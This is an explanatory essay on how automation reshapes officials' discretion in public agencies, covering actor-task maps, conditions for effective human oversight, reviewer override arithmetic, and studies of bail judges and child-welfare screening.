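Whoever sets the cutoff is choosing between wrongly refusing people and wrongly paying them. This is a policy decision, but in many offices a programmer will make it without noticing. Caseworkers don't see the choice either, because each of the 1,200 files shows only a total.

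Standardising has benefits. An automated decision does not depend on whether an official looked out of the window and saw who came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which found that decisions became legally much sounder when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. Partial automation may therefore be the worst of the three arrangements, although it is often presented as the cautious option.

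But a rule that ignores circumstances can also be arbitrary, because it treats people in different situations the same way. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when it produces a plainly unjust result. They also want agencies to publish their decision trees and parliaments to review how designers have translated the law. Someone still has to write the hardship clause and decide how a claimant invokes it.

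### Chains of agencies and new specialists

By the time Zouridis and colleagues returned to the subject in 2020, the systems had been linked. A Dutch child's birth certificate now triggers a child benefit application, which the parents only have to check. In 2014, computers made 77 per cent of child benefit decisions, and officials handled the rest because the system had flagged possible fraud or the family had some connection abroad. The outcome then goes to another agency, whose computers start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement.

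Employers' payroll software calculates the tax on wages, an employee insurance agency forwards the figures, and the tax administration uses them to establish each person's official income. Other agencies rely on that income for their own schemes, so a payroll clerk who enters the wrong figure may affect decisions at agencies the clerk has never heard of. In some of the systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, staff could not delete a coded decision that the agency had withdrawn, and could only add a note that it was wrong. In both of their cases, the decision rules had become virtually untraceable after years of additions, even for IT experts.

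Software developers and data analysts have gained influence. Agencies used to commission one large system, but now small teams of developers continually propose minor changes. At the traffic fines agency, these teams work in a separate building and bring their ideas to the managers, who choose among them. Data analysts look for patterns that help an agency identify which debts are worth pursuing or which taxpayers need little checking. Formally, neither group decides anything, because a minister or senior manager has to approve each change. Zouridis and colleagues call for research on how that approval works in practice, since managers who can only choose among a developer's proposals may have less control than their formal authority implies.

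Their claims apply to large agencies that make many similar decisions under detailed law. They expressly exclude schools, courts and social work. Both sets of cases are Dutch.

### Does automation remove discretion?

In public administration, the curtailment thesis holds that automation reduces officials' discretion, while the rival enablement thesis holds that better information helps officials use their judgement. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) finds evidence for both and concludes that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution. One of its examples is SALER, a system in the Spanish region of Valencia that looks for irregularities in public purchasing. Civil servants treat its alerts as starting points and may interpret or reject them. Software that flags problems for officials leaves them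 more room for judgement than software that proposes the answer.

In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) argue that the remaining discretion gathers at the points where an algorithmic system cannot produce a usable result without human judgement. They borrow this theory from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French state-owned industrial monopoly whose rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they had leeway over when and how to do it, and this gave them power that their rank did not.

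They apply the idea to three cases that other researchers had documented. In American criminal courts, judges received scores predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. It was uncertain how much weight the scores should have as evidence, and judges used their standing to ignore or criticise them. In Los Angeles, an algorithm ranked homeless people for housing on the basis of a survey. The uncertainty there was in how to record the answers, and staff at different agencies judged the same applicants differently, partly by the applicants' attitude. Staff could therefore influence the automatic ranking through how they filled in the survey.

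On online platforms that hand out small paid tasks, software accepts or rejects the work. Workers cannot overrule it, so they compare notes informally about what it will accept. It is a stretch to call this discretion, because the workers have taken on the supervisors' former work of interpreting unclear rules without any of their authority. Pääkkönen and colleagues recognise that duties shifted by automation can be a burden. They chose their cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases show that discretion can gather around uncertainty but not how often it does.

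In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish a strategic decision-maker, who chooses an algorithm to serve a social goal, from a practical decision-maker, who reviews its recommendations. They prove that the strategic decision-maker can choose the wrong algorithm by ignoring how reviewers will behave, even if reviewers may change only a small fraction of the recommendations. For example, if an employment office has 1,000 jobseekers and 100 training places, officials who may change 5 per cent of the recommendations can change 50 of them. They can then take places from 25 people and give them to 25 others, which redistributes a quarter of the places. Whether this helps depends on whether the officials know the policy's goal.

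Software can also hide discretion. Frank Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar studied Dutch subsidy allocation and found that the computer system recorded officials' decisions but not how much latitude they had used in reaching them. A manager reading those records could easily conclude that officials no longer used discretion. Zouridis and colleagues discuss this research, as do Goldsmith and Yang.

#### The survey of inspectors

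If the curtailment thesis is right, officials who work with an automated system should feel less free and therefore apply rules more strictly. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) tested this in *Automation and discretion* by studying inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority, who visit places such as restaurants, slaughterhouses and farms. The authority was introducing software called INSPECT, which turned an inspector's observations into a verdict, possibly including a fine. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to deviate from the verdict.

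In autumn 2018, 549 inspectors completed the survey, of whom 82 worked with INSPECT. The INSPECT users felt less free than the others, with a raw difference of about 0.7 of a point on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for how strictly inspectors obey rules in general, the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level, rather than the usual 5 per cent. INSPECT users were also slightly more legalistic, meaning that they stressed rules and sanctions. Contrary to the prediction, they paid more attention to the views of colleagues and others, though this too was significant only at the 10 per cent level. They explained rules and weighed mitigating circumstances about as much as other inspectors.

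The analysis did not support the explanation that inspectors' style was stricter because they felt less free. De Boer and Raaphorst suggest instead that the software may steer inspectors directly, through the observations it requires them to enter. If so, an official could change how they work without feeling any loss of discretion.

The survey is weak evidence on the broader question. It compares users with non-users at one moment, and the two groups may have differed before INSPECT was introduced. It measures the feeling of freedom with a single statement about whether the authority's intervention policy feels like a harness, which does not mention the software. It also has no data on inspectors' decisions, so it cannot show whether they changed. A few months later the minister stopped INSPECT's development because of its cost and poor management.

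#### Twenty-one studies in five sectors

The broadest comparison so far is Putri and Syahrina's 2026 review, *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*. It covers 21 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025 and classifies each sector by how automation affected discretion there.

| Sector | Studies | Effect on discretion | What people mostly still do |
|---|---|---|---|
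| Welfare and public health | 13 | Reduced | Handle unusual cases, conflicting records and appeals |
| Employment services | 4 | Reduced most | Enter data and occasionally override |
| Permits and similar administration | 2 | Supported, partly reduced | Make the final decision |
| Courts | 1 | Supported, partly reduced | Hear the case and decide |
| Policing | 1 | Largely unchanged | Decide, using the system as a check |

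The shift of discretion away from officials is clearest in employment services. Polish officials could override the category that an algorithm assigned to a jobseeker, but did so in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. The designers of the scoring had added criteria that were not in the legislation, such as a jobseeker's reasons for registering and willingness to commute. In Sweden, officials still formally made the decision but described themselves as operators of the system. Estonia's unemployment insurance law is so strict that, in Putri and Syahrina's account, the only discretion left is in writing the law.

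Counsellors in Portugal were an exception and kept using their own judgement, largely because the software was immature, poorly integrated and based on data from 2009 and 2010. Putri and Syahrina explain the differences between sectors mainly by how standardised the decisions already were, but the Portuguese case suggests that the quality of the system also matters.

The labels for the smaller sectors deserve little weight. The policing label rests on one study of AI that advises Dutch national security officials, and the review also lists that study as a welfare case. The court label rests on an experiment in which paralegals predicted judges' decisions correctly 67 per cent of the time without the software and 48 per cent with it, so "supported" is an odd description. The review also covers only open-access articles in English from a single database, and most of the countries studied are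 rich. The review is good evidence that the effects vary, but much weaker evidence of what effects to expect in a particular sector.

### Which tasks need human judgement

Researchers generally attribute this variation to the type of task. As de Boer and Raaphorst summarise it, *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* distinguishes deterministic tasks, in which a few rules are enough to reach an accurate decision, from nondeterministic ones, in which values conflict or there is too much or too little information to identify one best answer. Justin Bullock, one of the paper's authors, argues that complex and uncertain tasks call for human discretion. For example, checking whether a child has turned 18 is deterministic, but deciding which of two separated parents a child mainly lives with is often nondeterministic.

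Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) add that the type of agency matters. They compared health insurance auditing with policing and found that AI's effect on discretion does not change steadily from street-level to system-level agencies. They also suggest that AI may push agencies towards the system-level form even where staff had resisted earlier software. Agencies may therefore stop leaving work to people even when it needs judgement.

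Mitrou and colleagues turn the idea into conditions that an agency can check. They call for more human control and discretion in complex decisions where:

- some of the relevant facts are unstructured, such as a letter or a conversation, or nobody can list them in advance;
- the past cases from which a model learned its rules do not contain all of those facts;
- it is unclear which law applies;
- the decision has to balance competing rights, interests or values.

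They also report that a public body abandoned an AI tool for housing benefit applications because the legislation changed too often for the tool to estimate incomes. Even a clear rule can be poorly suited to a model trained on past cases if the rule changes often.

Mitrou and colleagues accept full automation only where the law leaves little or no discretion and nobody can reasonably expect harm to the people concerned. The second requirement is very strict. A speeding fine is meant to harm the driver, so the Dutch system would fail this requirement however clear the speed limit is. A more workable requirement would depend on how serious the harm is and whether the person affected can easily get a wrong decision reversed.

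The conditions apply to each task in a claim separately. Comparing Marta's income with the limit needs no judgement once the income is right. Establishing the income does need judgement, because the answer may be in a payslip or a phone call, but the city automated both tasks. Agencies often define a hard case as one that is hard for the software. Dutch officials handle child benefit claims with a foreign connection themselves, partly because the data are not available digitally or the rules cost too much to program. But a case can be easy for the software, as when it adds up Marta's wages, and still need a person.

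The city could instead let the software merge pairs of names that score above 95 and send those between 85 and 95 to a caseworker. In the example, the caseworker would review 1,400 pairs a year, of which 1,100 are duplicates and 300 are separate employers. At ten minutes each, they would take about 230 hours, or roughly six weeks of one person's time. Marta's claim would be among them if her employer's two names scored 91. The 100 claimants whose duplicates score below 85, a cutoff the designer sets, would still have to find the mistake themselves and appeal.

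## How to map actors and tasks against the degree of automation

An actor-task map is a table of who does what at each stage of a decision, how much of each task the software does, and what each person can do to change the result. It gives every task its own degree of automation, and it puts the people who design a system in the same table as the people who use it. An analyst can build one in five steps:

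1. List the tasks, including those that come before any claim arrives and those that follow the decision.
2. List the actors, including the software.
3. For each task, mark who performs it, who approves it, who can change the result and who only hears about it.
4. Enter the degree of automation, whether the person or the software judges first, and what happens if the person does nothing.
5. For each person who can change a result, record what information they see, how much time they have and what authority they hold.

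### Tasks and actors

The easiest way to start the list of tasks is to follow one case through the four stages, from gathering information to carrying out the choice. But this misses tasks that don't appear in a case file, such as setting the income limit, the cutoff for matching employers' names and the score at which the software flags a case for a caseworker. After the decision, someone also has to sample refusals, hear appeals and look for patterns across many cases. A map without these tasks would leave out the designers and vendors.

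A task is small enough to map when one degree of automation and one set of actors describe all of it. "Gather the evidence" is too large, because software collects Marta's wage records but a clerk types in her landlord's letter.

The list of actors names roles rather than individuals, and software has its own entry. Bouzekri and colleagues, who model tasks for designers of partly automated systems, give one program several roles if it does several jobs. The claimant and outside companies, such as the vendor, also belong on the list.

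No one person in an organisation is likely to know all the actors and tasks. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their oversight template for four fields, including hiring and air traffic control, they found that detailed answers required people who do the work, technical staff, and specialists in governance and ethics. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses a chart of stakeholders against stages of a system's life to plan interviews. The cells are empty, and interviewers ask more questions where a group probably has a large role. One of the paper's interview questions is who has oversight. Asking several people is useful because a manager and a caseworker may give different answers, and the map should record the disagreement.

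### Who can change the result

Many organisations already use a responsibility assignment (RACI) chart, which shows who is responsible for each task (does the work), accountable for it (answers for it), consulted and informed. *HADA* (2025), a proposal for keeping automated decisions in line with an organisation's aims, fills one in for a loan decision. Business managers own the strategy, data scientists have technical responsibility, and automated services issue the decisions and log them for audit. An audit manager and a manager for values and ethics take part only when someone needs their expertise.

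The four letters do not show who has the power to change a result. People can ignore the advice of someone they consult, and an accountable manager may have no way to change an individual loan decision. The letters also do not show who decides when to call in the ethics manager, and therefore who controls which cases the ethics manager sees.

Such charts are still useful for finding gaps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assigns seven control functions to four institutional layers and finds that the external layer is neither accountable for nor consulted on any of these functions, although all the records are ultimately meant for it. Claimants are in a similar position when a city's chart lists them only as people to inform.

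An actor-task map therefore needs a separate entry for who can change the result and how many cases the change affects. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, software scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. The hiring manager can ignore one applicant's score, while a technician or a compliance officer can stop the scoring for everyone. The division of powers is less helpful in Marta's city, where a caseworker who notices that the software counted her wages twice can correct only her claim. The designer could correct all such claims by changing the cutoff for matching names, but never sees a claim.

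Some frameworks instead assign one form of oversight to a whole system. For example, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, base the form of oversight on the risk of the AI use, with a human in the loop if the risk is high or medium and on the loop if it is low. This helps an organisation decide how much oversight a system needs, but not where in the process that oversight should take place.

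### Who judges first

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often makes a system look safer than it is, much as "greenwashing" makes a product look cleaner. They want descriptions to cover who takes part, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any real effect. They also observe that the levels on most automation scales differ in sequence and initiative. Sequence is whether the software's suggestion comes before or after the person's own judgement. Initiative is whether the software acts unless someone stops it, or waits for an instruction.

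The map records initiative by stating what happens if the person does nothing. It has to record the order of work separately, because two caseworkers with the same powers can work in opposite orders. One reads "total income 2,400, refuse" and then decides whether to open the payslips. The other adds up the payslips, writes down 1,500, and only then sees the software's total. The first may never look for a discrepancy, but the second will almost certainly notice it.

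Anchoring is the pull that a number exerts on later estimates. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 312 people recruited online, who saw an anchor either before or after the information they needed. The study measured the distance between their estimates and the anchor as a share of the distance between the anchor and the true value, so 0 would mean that people repeated the anchor. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards. For an anchor of 2,400 and a true income of 1,500, these averages would mean estimates of about 1,940 and 1,790. Seeing the anchor later reduced its effect but did not remove it. Caseworkers with payslips in front of them may be harder to sway than people recruited online.

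*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure that enforces the safer order by hiding the language model's output until the accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 per cent. The paper leaves open how this affects reliance on the model, since an accountant might stick to a wrong first estimate. The record is still useful for checking later whether the accountant changed their mind after seeing the output. But the procedure takes longer than a quick check, because a caseworker, for example, would have to add up the wages before seeing the software's total.

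### What makes a human entry count

If the map lists the caseworker as able to change a result, this may mean only that a rule permits it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when a person who supervises a system can actually reduce its risks. They call such a person effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects.
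- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on any available course of action and carry it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do what the role requires.

On their account, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and a responsible person with fitting intentions is effective. A caseworker who could not have known about the double-counted wages is therefore not morally responsible for Marta's refusal, despite approving it.

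A person without causal power may still appear to have choices. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options, and their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that by default ignores what the person does. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still real. In Marta's city, a "disagree" button that adds a comment to the file while the refusal goes ahead would be a pseudo-option, whereas a button that sends the file to a supervisor for a signature would be a real option, though an unattractive one. An analyst can find out which kind the city has by entering a disagreement in a test case and checking whether the letter changes.

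Gaube and colleagues ask whether the information is available, whether the person notices it and whether they interpret it correctly, and epistemic access can fail at each point. Marta's payslips are in the file, so the information is available. A caseworker who sees only the total on the screen will not notice the error, and one who opens the file may still mistake two spellings of an employer's name for two jobs. The city could help caseworkers notice the error by showing the payslips beside the total, and help them interpret the payslips correctly by training them to recognise duplicates. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight.

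Self-control fails when the work makes attention impossible to sustain. One example is overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

A person's intentions can conflict with their role even when they mean no harm. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates and also correct the system's unfairness. The manager can't do both if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. Having to justify decisions may make people more careful, but if they have to write a report only when they override the system, they may accept outputs they believe are wrong. The map should therefore note whether overriding the system takes more work than accepting its output.

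Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because the answer depends on the context. They also acknowledge that some of the links they draw between the conditions and practical factors, such as training or time pressure, still need empirical research. An analyst can use the conditions to find entries that clearly fail them, but not to confirm that the other entries meet them.

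### Counting the hours

Checking whether people have enough time is easier because it only takes arithmetic. Suppose Marta's city has three caseworkers, each with 120 hours a month for reviews. In a full review, which takes 30 minutes, the caseworker opens the file, compares the payslips with the software's total and writes down the reason for the decision. The caseworkers' combined 360 hours are enough for 720 full reviews a month.

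The software flags new claims as well as awards already in payment, which it scores again every month. At first it flags 1,000 cases a month. Then the vendor updates the model, and it flags 3,000. If *F* is the number of flagged cases, the share that can get a full review is

(3 × 120) ÷ (0.5 × *F*) = 720 ÷ *F*

This is 72 per cent with 1,000 flagged cases and 24 per cent with 3,000. The update does not change the caseworkers' job descriptions, and the city can truthfully say that a human decides each of these cases.

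Both percentages are upper limits, because they assume that the remaining cases simply wait. Suppose the city expects caseworkers to close every flagged case, and they spend four minutes on each one that doesn't get a full review. If *x* is the number of full reviews, the available 21,600 minutes have to cover both kinds of work:

30*x* + 4(*F* − *x*) = 21,600

With 1,000 flagged cases, caseworkers can do 676 full reviews and 324 quick checks. With 3,000, they can do only 369 full reviews, because the 2,631 quick checks take nearly half their time. By tripling the number of cases that go to a person, the update nearly halved the number that get a full review. The city would need 12.5 caseworkers to fully review all 3,000.

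In four workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts from psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer that the AI graded badly, or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were small and aimed at designing a better interface, so they do not establish which approach catches the most errors.

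The city could also have caseworkers fully review every flagged case in which the software recommends refusal. If there are 600 such cases among the 3,000 flagged, these reviews would take 300 hours, leaving 60 hours for the other 2,400 cases, or 90 seconds each. This would protect people like Marta but let more mistaken payments through. If nobody in charge decides how to divide the time, each caseworker will do so alone, by developing the kind of routine that Lipsky described.

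### The filled map

The table maps a flagged case such as Marta's after the vendor's update. "One case" and "all cases" indicate how far a change reaches.

| Task | Degree of automation | Performs it | Approves it | Can change the result | Only hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the income limit | None | Council | Council | Council, all cases | Manager, caseworkers |
| Set the cutoff for matching names | None | Designer | Nobody | Designer, all cases | Nobody |
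| Set the score that flags a case | None | Vendor | Manager, by not objecting | Manager, all cases | Caseworkers |
| Supply details of jobs and wages | Low: form checks for empty fields | Marta | Nobody | Marta, until she submits the form | Nobody |
| Collect and match wage records | High: software acts alone | Software | Nobody | Caseworker, one case | Nobody |
| Add up income and score the case | High: software acts alone | Software | Nobody | Caseworker, one case, the total only | Nobody |
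| Choose which flagged cases get a full review | None | Caseworkers | Nobody | Supervisor, through targets | Nobody |
| Grant or refuse | Medium: software recommends | Software | Caseworker | Caseworker, one case | Supervisor |
| Check a sample of refusals | None | Supervisor | Nobody | Supervisor, sampled cases | Caseworker |
| Send the letter | High: software acts alone | Software | Nobody | Nobody | Marta |
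| Decide an appeal, if Marta makes one | None | Appeal officer | Nobody | Appeal officer, one case | Marta, caseworker |
| Look for patterns across refusals | None | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The last row shows that the city has not assigned anyone to systemic oversight. The cutoff for matching names is also a problem, because one designer sets it without approval, although it affects more people than any caseworker's decision.

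A smaller table covers the people who can change a result and how well they meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions.

| Person and task | What they see | Time | If they do nothing | Weakest condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, cutoff for names | Test data, no live claims | No deadline | The old cutoff stays | Epistemic access |
| Manager, flagging score | The vendor's summary of the update | Two weeks | The vendor's score takes effect | Epistemic access |
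| Caseworker, flagged case | The recommendation first; payslips only if they open the file | 30 minutes or 4 minutes | The case waits | Epistemic access, in quick checks |
| Supervisor, sampled refusal | The caseworker's note and the software's total | 10 minutes | The refusal goes out | Fitting intentions, because the supervisor also has a target for closing cases |
| Appeal officer, appeal | Marta's letter and payslips | One hour | The refusal stands | Causal power, which extends only to people who appeal |

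Together, the two tables show how several people could miss the error in Marta's refusal. The supervisor's check adds little protection, because it relies on the same wrong total that misled the caseworker. The appeal officer is the only person who always sees the payslips, but is involved only when a claimant appeals. The manager formally approves the flagging score, but reviews it from a summary that the vendor wrote, and the new score takes effect unless the manager objects within two weeks. This arrangement is closer to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale than to level 5, with the vendor in the computer's place.

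These entries describe what people are able to do. Measuring their exercised discretion requires data on their decisions.

### Task models and interdependence analysis

A task that needs more detail than a table cell can hold can be drawn as a task model, a diagram that breaks a job into its smallest steps. Bouzekri and colleagues use a notation called HAMSTERS, in which the person and the software each have their own tree of steps, connected by events. For example, when the software displays a list of choices, this triggers the person's step of reading them, and the person's click triggers the software's next step. A crown marks a step in which someone has the authority to decide, and a pair of scales marks a step whose outcome someone is responsible for.

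One demonstration of the notation uses a game in which two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the winner is the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15. In one version, the software suggests a number and the player either accepts it or asks for another. The model lists everything the player has to do before answering, such as reading the suggestion, memorising it and checking the numbers that both players already hold. The player and the software share responsibility, because the player has to confirm the right number and the software has to process that confirmation correctly.

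A task model of Marta's claim would include opening the file, finding the payslips, adding up the wages and comparing the result with the screen. It would show that a caseworker can approve the refusal without taking any of these steps. The model would also help analysts check the estimate of 30 minutes for a full review. But the notation describes only correct actions, so analysts need to describe mistakes separately. Drawing every step of every task in a benefit office would take a lot of work, so the method suits the few tasks where the map indicates a possible problem.

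Interdependence analysis starts with who could help with a task. In the version Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, the analyst lists the abilities a task requires, then records who could perform it and whether support from the other party is necessary, helpful or impossible. Colours indicate how well each arrangement would work. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) applies the method to a robot and its operator approaching and opening a door. Green means that an ability generally works well, yellow that it is not fully reliable, orange that it is not good enough, and red that it is missing or never works. Arrows show which steps depend on which, so a designer can see where an unreliable ability causes trouble later.

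In *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) consider whether someone is willing to do a task and whether circumstances permit it, as well as whether they can do it. The answers depend on the person's role. For example, someone may be happy to carry a light object alone but not together with a robot, and may still want the robot's help with a heavy one. The framework distinguishes hard interdependence, where a task can't succeed without both parties, from soft interdependence, where help only improves the result. Nine people evaluated it in interviews and a focus group about a search-and-rescue scenario, so there is little evidence yet that it leads to better designs.

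In Marta's city, the method draws attention to Marta herself, whom the other tools treat mainly as a recipient of letters. Someone has to help the software match employers whose names are only fairly similar, but it need not be a caseworker. Marta knows whether she has two employers or three, and could answer at once if the online form showed her the matched records. She is willing to answer because she wants the support, but a claimant could also gain by answering falsely. The city would therefore need some way to check the answers, though this would probably take less time than searching the file.

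### What a table cannot show

The map lists appeals and the cutoff for names in separate rows and doesn't show whether the designer ever learns the outcome of an appeal. If the designer doesn't, Marta can win her appeal while the software goes on counting other people's wages twice. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to air traffic control, they had to describe such connections separately from the entries for each layer of oversight. They explain how controllers report incidents to supervisors, who pass them on to design and safety teams, and how software changes often go through weeks of simulation before they return to the control room.

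A table also hides influence that passes through several rows. The vendor's update raises the number of flagged cases, so caseworkers have less time for each one and become more likely to approve a wrong refusal. Every cell can be accurate without showing this chain, and the vendor has no entry in the row for granting or refusing a claim. An analyst has to add the connections, for instance by drawing the same actors as a network.

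Links between organisations are even harder to capture, because the map covers tasks within the city's own process. The employer whose name appears under two spellings could prevent the error from recurring by correcting its payroll data, but it has no row in the table and may never learn that its records led to a refusal.

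## Whether people use the discretion they are given

An actor-task map can show that Marta's caseworker may overrule the software, but not how often caseworkers do so or whether they are right when they do. The override rate is the easiest figure to obtain, because software can log it, but it is hard to interpret. A low rate, as with the police in Durham, can mean that people defer to the software or agree with it, and a high rate can mean that they are correcting its mistakes or making their own.

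### Measuring exercised discretion

An analyst needs three quantities to tell these cases apart:

- *e* is the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong.
- *h* is the chance that a reviewer overrides a wrong recommendation.
- *f* is the chance that a reviewer overrides a right one.

Suppose the only possible outcomes are to grant or to refuse, so that overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it. Some errors survive because the reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation, and others are new because the reviewer overrides a right one. The final error rate is

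*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without a reviewer, the error rate would be *e*. Review therefore reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce, that is, if *eh* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

Take 1,000 recommendations with *e* = 0.10, *h* = 0.40 and *f* = 0.05. Of the 100 wrong recommendations, the reviewer corrects 40. Of the 900 right ones, the reviewer spoils 45. The city ends up with 105 wrong decisions instead of 100, so review has raised the error rate from 10 per cent to 10.5 per cent. Yet the reviewer has overridden 85 recommendations, and a manager who saw only this 8.5 per cent override rate might take it as a sign of healthy scrutiny. Three reviewers with the same override rate can produce very different results:

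| Reviewer | *h* | *f* | Overrides per 1,000 | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 0.67 | 0.02 | 85 | 51 |
| In the example | 0.40 | 0.05 | 85 | 105 |
| Overriding at random | 0.085 | 0.085 | 85 | 168 |

The condition can also be written as *h* ÷ *f* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*. When 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong one as a right one for review to reduce errors. The reviewer in the example is only eight times as likely. The same reviewer would help if the software were worse, cutting an error rate of 20 per cent to 16 per cent, but would do more harm if it were better, raising an error rate of 2 per cent to about 6 per cent.

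The formula counts all mistakes equally. If the 40 corrections spare people a wrongful refusal and the 45 new errors are small overpayments, the city may reasonably prefer to keep the reviewer. The override rate does not measure the size of these gains either. In Pokharel and colleagues' model of scarce overrides, doubling the benefit of every possible override also doubles the value of saving one for later, so the best policy is to override exactly as often as before.

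Estimating *h* and *f* requires knowing the right answer. Marta's city could have a second caseworker fully review a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendations. The sample would have to be large, though. Among 200 cases with *e* = 0.10, only about 20 recommendations would be wrong. If the first caseworker had overridden eight of them, *h* could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

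In other settings, the decision prevents anyone from finding out the answer. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, the defendant cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether they would have turned up if released.

### Bail judges and a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 bail cases in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges could depart from the recommendation for any reason. They overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

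Defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their cases indicate how often defendants in general would commit misconduct if released. From these cases, Angelova and colleagues estimated what the misconduct rate would be if the algorithm released the same share of defendants as a particular judge. Keeping the share the same separates a judge's skill at predicting misconduct from the judge's leniency.

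On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 per cent did worse than a rule that released defendants at random. The misconduct rate was 15.9 per cent among the defendants judges released, and would have been an estimated 14.7 per cent if judges had released everyone. This implies that the defendants kept in jail were, on average, less risky than those released.

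The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They did not override it noticeably more or less often than their colleagues, as the formula would lead one to expect. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not distinguish them either. Only a background in law enforcement reliably did, and judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to do better than the algorithm.

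These figures depend on extrapolating from lenient judges to defendants whom most judges would detain. Angelova and colleagues tried several methods, and in one that relied less on extrapolation, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse. There is less evidence about what the best judges do differently. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, calls this evidence suggestive because the study covers only 62 judges. The review also describes a 2019 laboratory study with a similar result, in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

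The law in this city requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so accuracy is a fair test of their decisions. Officials elsewhere often have to weigh several aims, so they may be right to depart from a risk score even when it is accurate.

### Child-welfare screening

Workers on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have to weigh such aims when they decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, software has given each report a score from 1 to 20 based on the estimated likelihood that a child will be removed from home or reported again. The software labels the reports with the highest risk of removal as mandatory investigations, but a worker can still decide against investigating if a supervisor approves.

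For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display wrong scores. Some database queries returned zeros in place of a family's real history, so the displayed score could be too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 11,802 reports. Workers investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

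The workers also noticed when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 per cent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The workers had evidently found information in these reports that the score did not reflect.

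These results do not give *h* and *f* directly. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the score the model was meant to produce, and that intended score may itself be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger. Workers also declined to investigate many cases that the software had labelled correctly, and some of those decisions may have been sound. The study does show that workers did not simply follow the displayed score, even when disagreeing with it required a supervisor's approval.

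#### Racial disparities

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, estimate that if the software had decided alone in the same county, it would have sent investigators to 67.9 per cent of the Black children reported and 50.0 per cent of the white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The workers who used the software investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 points. The gap was 7.8 points before the county introduced the software, so the workers mostly kept their earlier pattern instead of adopting the software's.

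Software acting alone would have investigated more children of both races than the workers did, so part of the difference between the gaps may come from the number of investigations rather than from the workers' judgement about individual children. A comparison at equal investigation rates, like the one Angelova and colleagues made for judges, would settle this.

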